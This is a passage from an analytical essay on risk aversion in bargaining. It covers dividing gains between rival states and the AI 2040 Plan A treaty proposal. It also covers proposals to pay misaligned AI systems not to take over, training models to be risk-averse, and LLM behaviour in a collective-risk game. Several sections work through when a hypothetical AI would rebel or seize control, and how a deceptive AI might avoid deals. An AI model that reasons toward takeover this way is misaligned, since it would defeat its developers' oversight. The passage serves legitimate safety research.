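With logarithmic utility, an actor whose chance of winning exceeds 91 percent would reject a promised half even if delivery were certain. If γ is 2 or more, the choice depends almost entirely on whether q is larger than p.

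High risk aversion therefore favors sharing much less strongly when promises are unreliable. An actor with a γ of 2 would give up an even-odds gamble for about 2 guaranteed units. But if the promise is only 50 percent likely to be kept, the actor would have to be promised the whole prize of 2,000 units. The required share falls quickly as the promise becomes more reliable, to 50 units at a delivery probability of 51 percent and 6 units at 60 percent.

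The promise must be more reliable if betrayal is worse than defeat, for instance because the actor has disarmed. Suppose a betrayed actor keeps 0.1 units, while one that fights and loses keeps 1 unit. If the actor has an even chance of winning a fight, the delivery probability needed to accept an even split rises from 55 to 66 percent when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), and from 50 to 95 percent when γ is 2. If the actor would instead notice a breach in time to fight with a 30 percent chance of winning, the required probability falls from 55 to 33 percent with logarithmic utility.

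### Making a division hold

No court can force rival states to honor a division, so they need another way to raise q. They could grow at the same pace and each keep the ability to retaliate. Neither would then have a reason to break an even split unless it thought a surprise attack had a chance of success above p*. With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold expansion, that limit is 91 percent, so the two sides' strength only needs to be roughly balanced. But small differences in growth compound. If two equal sides grow by 30 and 25 percent a year, the first is nearly three times as large as the second after 26 years. A technical breakthrough could also remove the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

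The rivals could instead divide the expansion into stages and renegotiate at each one, so neither has to trust the other with everything at once. But this gives up much of the benefit of growth. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If an actor looks only one doubling ahead, and a loser keeps what it had when the stage began, the break-even probability is 63 percent with logarithmic utility, compared with 91 percent for a single decision about the whole expansion. A more farsighted actor would also count the later growth it might lose.

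The two sides could also have AI systems carry out the agreement and refuse any order to break it. They would both have to verify that the systems would refuse, and that nobody could secretly retrain or replace them. Thornley and MacAskill note that developers can't safely train an AI on genuine opportunities to take over, so they must hope that good behavior in other situations carries over. Developers would likewise have to hope that an AI trained in other situations would uphold a treaty when breaking it would give one side dominance.

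A joint enforcer, such as an international body with its own forces or computing power, could punish whichever side cheats. But it must be stronger than the cheater to do so, and whoever captures it may therefore gain dominance. An enforcer too weak to give its captor dominance may also be too weak to enforce the division.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed current proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), combines rough balance with mutual inspection. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes long scenarios about AI. In the scenario, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a deal between all major world powers. The plan doesn't set out shares of future resources, but a deal that stops either side from racing ahead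 would make a later division easier to enforce.

In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance, with no single global regulator. They report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new center. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that manufacturers would sell chips only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both countries watching. The project estimates that it could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

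A country might still sign the deal and cheat. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the group's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of victory. The reader objects that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever the outcome, because the deal would slow the United States.

Whether cheating is worthwhile depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a cheater keeps its half unless inspectors catch it, and has a 10 percent chance of winning everything after a thousandfold expansion. With logarithmic utility, winning adds only 0.69 to the value of an even split, so a 10 percent chance of it is worth 0.069. A penalty that leaves the cheater with 1 unit lowers its utility by 6.9, so a 1 percent chance of that penalty is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty takes only a tenth of the cheater's share, the chance of getting caught has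 to be about 66 percent.

Counting chips may also become a much less useful form of inspection. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter worries that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another replies that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms.

Friedman, a harsher critic, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a breach but can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as power shifts. For example, access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. The plan would also put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them in retaliation. Friedman thinks these exposed assets could encourage a first strike, since their owner might lose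 them by waiting.

Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 percent. If collapse were as bad as losing a contest, q would be 52 percent. At even odds of winning the contest, that is slightly too low for an actor with logarithmic utility to prefer the agreement, and just high enough for one with a γ of 2. But a collapse might restart the race. If the odds of winning were the same as before, an actor would have lost nothing by trying the agreement first.

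The deal is also less likely to last until the economy has grown a thousandfold if growth is slower. A 48 percent chance of collapse over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.3 percent a year. If the economy doubled every year, a thousandfold expansion would take ten years, and the deal would have a 52 percent chance of lasting that long. At 30 percent annual growth, the same expansion would take 26 years, and the chance would be 18 percent.

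### When an AI system might gamble

The party that might gamble on dominance could also be an AI system whose goals differ from those of its developers. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying such a system to cooperate. If the system values resources linearly, the payment needed could be impractically large. Suppose it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over and a 51 percent chance of receiving what people promise it. They would then have to promise it about 98 percent of everything to make cooperation the better option.

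They therefore suggest training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function introduced earlier, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. If α is 0.01, each dollar adds about 1 percent less utility than the one before, so the value of an extra dollar halves with every $69 of wealth. Utility rises from 0 toward an upper limit of 1.

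A CARA agent's choices depend on the differences between amounts, not their ratios, so adding $1 million to every outcome doesn't change what it chooses. Its relative risk aversion, γ, is α times its wealth. With an α of 0.01, γ is 1 at $100 and 100 at $10,000.

In their main example, a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and so does a broken promise. A successful rebellion brings an arbitrarily large prize, with a utility of almost 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51·(1 − e^(−αx)). The AI prefers to cooperate if e^(−αx) is below 0.01/0.51. For any q and p, the condition is:

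x > (1/α) · ln[q / (q − p)]

The logarithm of 51 is 3.93, so $394 is enough when α is 0.01, and about $3.94 million is enough when α is 0.000001. At a discount rate of 10 percent, these sums equal wages of about 10 cents and $1,000 a day.

The next table uses the same formula with an α of 0.01. The amounts are illustrations, except for the $394, and are rounded up.

| Chance that the AI gets paid | Payment needed if takeover has a 50% chance | Payment needed if takeover has a 90% chance |
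|---|---|---|
| 51% | $394 | no payment is enough |
| 60% | $180 | no payment is enough |
| 91% | $80 | $452 |
| 99% | $71 | $240 |

As with states whose γ is 2 or more, everything depends on whether q exceeds p. Once it does, the necessary payment is small.

### Why not CRRA?

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA partly because its utility always has an upper limit, while CRRA utility has one only when γ is above 1. CARA also gives a finite utility to a failed rebel that has nothing, whereas CRRA gives it minus infinity if γ is 1 or more.

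A second reason is that CRRA agents take bigger risks as they get richer. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150 if it had $200, but accept if it had $1,000. A CARA agent with an α of 0.01 would refuse the bet at any level of wealth. As the paper acknowledges, this makes CARA a poor description of people, but it is a useful target for an AI that might accumulate money. CARA also simplifies training, because developers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is.

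The last advantage of CARA is that an agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes taking them all, because their certainty equivalents add up. A CRRA agent that refuses one favorable bet may accept a long series of them, because gains and losses tend to average out. An AI with many copies might use this reasoning to conclude that they should all gamble together, but the argument gives a CARA agent no reason to abandon its caution.

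### Limits of paying for cooperation

Payment can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill concede this and aim their proposal at earlier systems, which could reveal their goals or help with safety research before stronger ones arrive. Even those systems may doubt they will be paid. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, users will make fake offers, and society may change completely before a deferred payment is due. Thornley and MacAskill suggest building a record of actual payments, making public commitments, using charitable trusts and perhaps giving AIs legal rights to own property.

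Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI with an α of 0.01 prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. A more risk-averse AI, with an α of 0.1, would steal the $10. A very cautious AI might also disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. If the instruction made a tiny risk a thousand times larger, the AI would obey only if it was more than 99.9 percent sure that it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe.

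Some critics think risk-neutral AIs could be more useful in one respect, because they might attempt a takeover while they are still weak. A failed attempt would be more convincing evidence of danger than an AI quietly accepting money. But an early attempt might succeed. Critics also worry that a deceptive AI trained to be cautious would avoid deals as well as rebellion, since revealing its goals is risky too.

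Another objection is that people are a source of uncertainty, so a cautious AI might seize control to make its future safer. The formula suggests that the AI would need to be very confident of success. With an α of 0.01, a guaranteed $800 provides 99.97 percent of the highest possible utility, so the AI would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than that. But if it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that people won't pay, a 95 percent chance of success is enough to make it rebel, however large the promised payment.

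### Can training make models risk-averse?

All this assumes that developers can train the right preferences into a model. Kristina Zhang and co-authors earlier trained models on small gambles and found that some of the caution carried over to enormous ones. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried describing a character instead in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote twelve short constitutions with first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse" and a target α of 0.01. A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions acted as a teacher. The model in training answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and the researchers adjusted it to match the teacher's word probabilities so that it would behave the same way without the instructions.

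The training covered two Gemma and two Qwen models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. The tests presented hypothetical gambles in a format that the training had left out. In one, the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses everything. The second option's average net gain is nearly 48 times as large, but a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 chooses the first.

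With sums this large, such an agent's choice depends almost entirely on which option has the smaller chance of ruin. A model could therefore answer correctly by learning a crude rule instead of the intended utility function. Dhoot and colleagues checked for this with gambles close to the point of indifference, and the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every one.

The Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on the standard test, while the Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words or requiring an action instead of an answer, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time. Models trained directly on gambles did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. Caution about money carried over strongly to computing time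 in the Gemma models, but only weakly to lives saved or a user's money.

The training also increased all four models' preference for immediate reward. This matters because Thornley and MacAskill want to defer payment for work that people can't yet evaluate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a payment made in five years has to be about $633 to be worth $394 today, and an AI that discounts the future more heavily would need more.

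### Language models in a collective-risk game

Researchers can also look for risk aversion in models that nobody has trained to be risk-averse. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five commercial models play a game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and can put up to 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per player, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left.

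When the risk of catastrophe was above zero, four of the five models paid about 20 units whether it was high or low. A risk-averse player might do this even at low risk. If r is the chance of catastrophe, paying leaves 20 units for certain, while contributing nothing and missing the target leaves 40 units with probability 1 − r and otherwise nothing. Under CRRA, the certain 20 is better if:

γ ≥ 1 − log₂[1/(1−r)]

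At a 10 percent risk, γ has to be at least 0.85. But four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, and no value of γ can explain that, because a player is then choosing between a guaranteed 20 units and a guaranteed 40. Huynh and colleagues conclude that models may follow a default, such as paying an equal share, instead of responding to the stakes.

The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, which contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every other level, consistent with a γ of 0.85 or more. When the instructions said that only its own final payoff mattered, it still contributed about 20 units at a 90 percent risk, but its average contribution at a 10 percent risk fell to 7.7 units, which suggests a lower γ. With the same instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 units at 10 percent,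 as a player with a γ above 0.85 might. The γ that a model's choices imply can therefore depend on a single sentence in its instructions.
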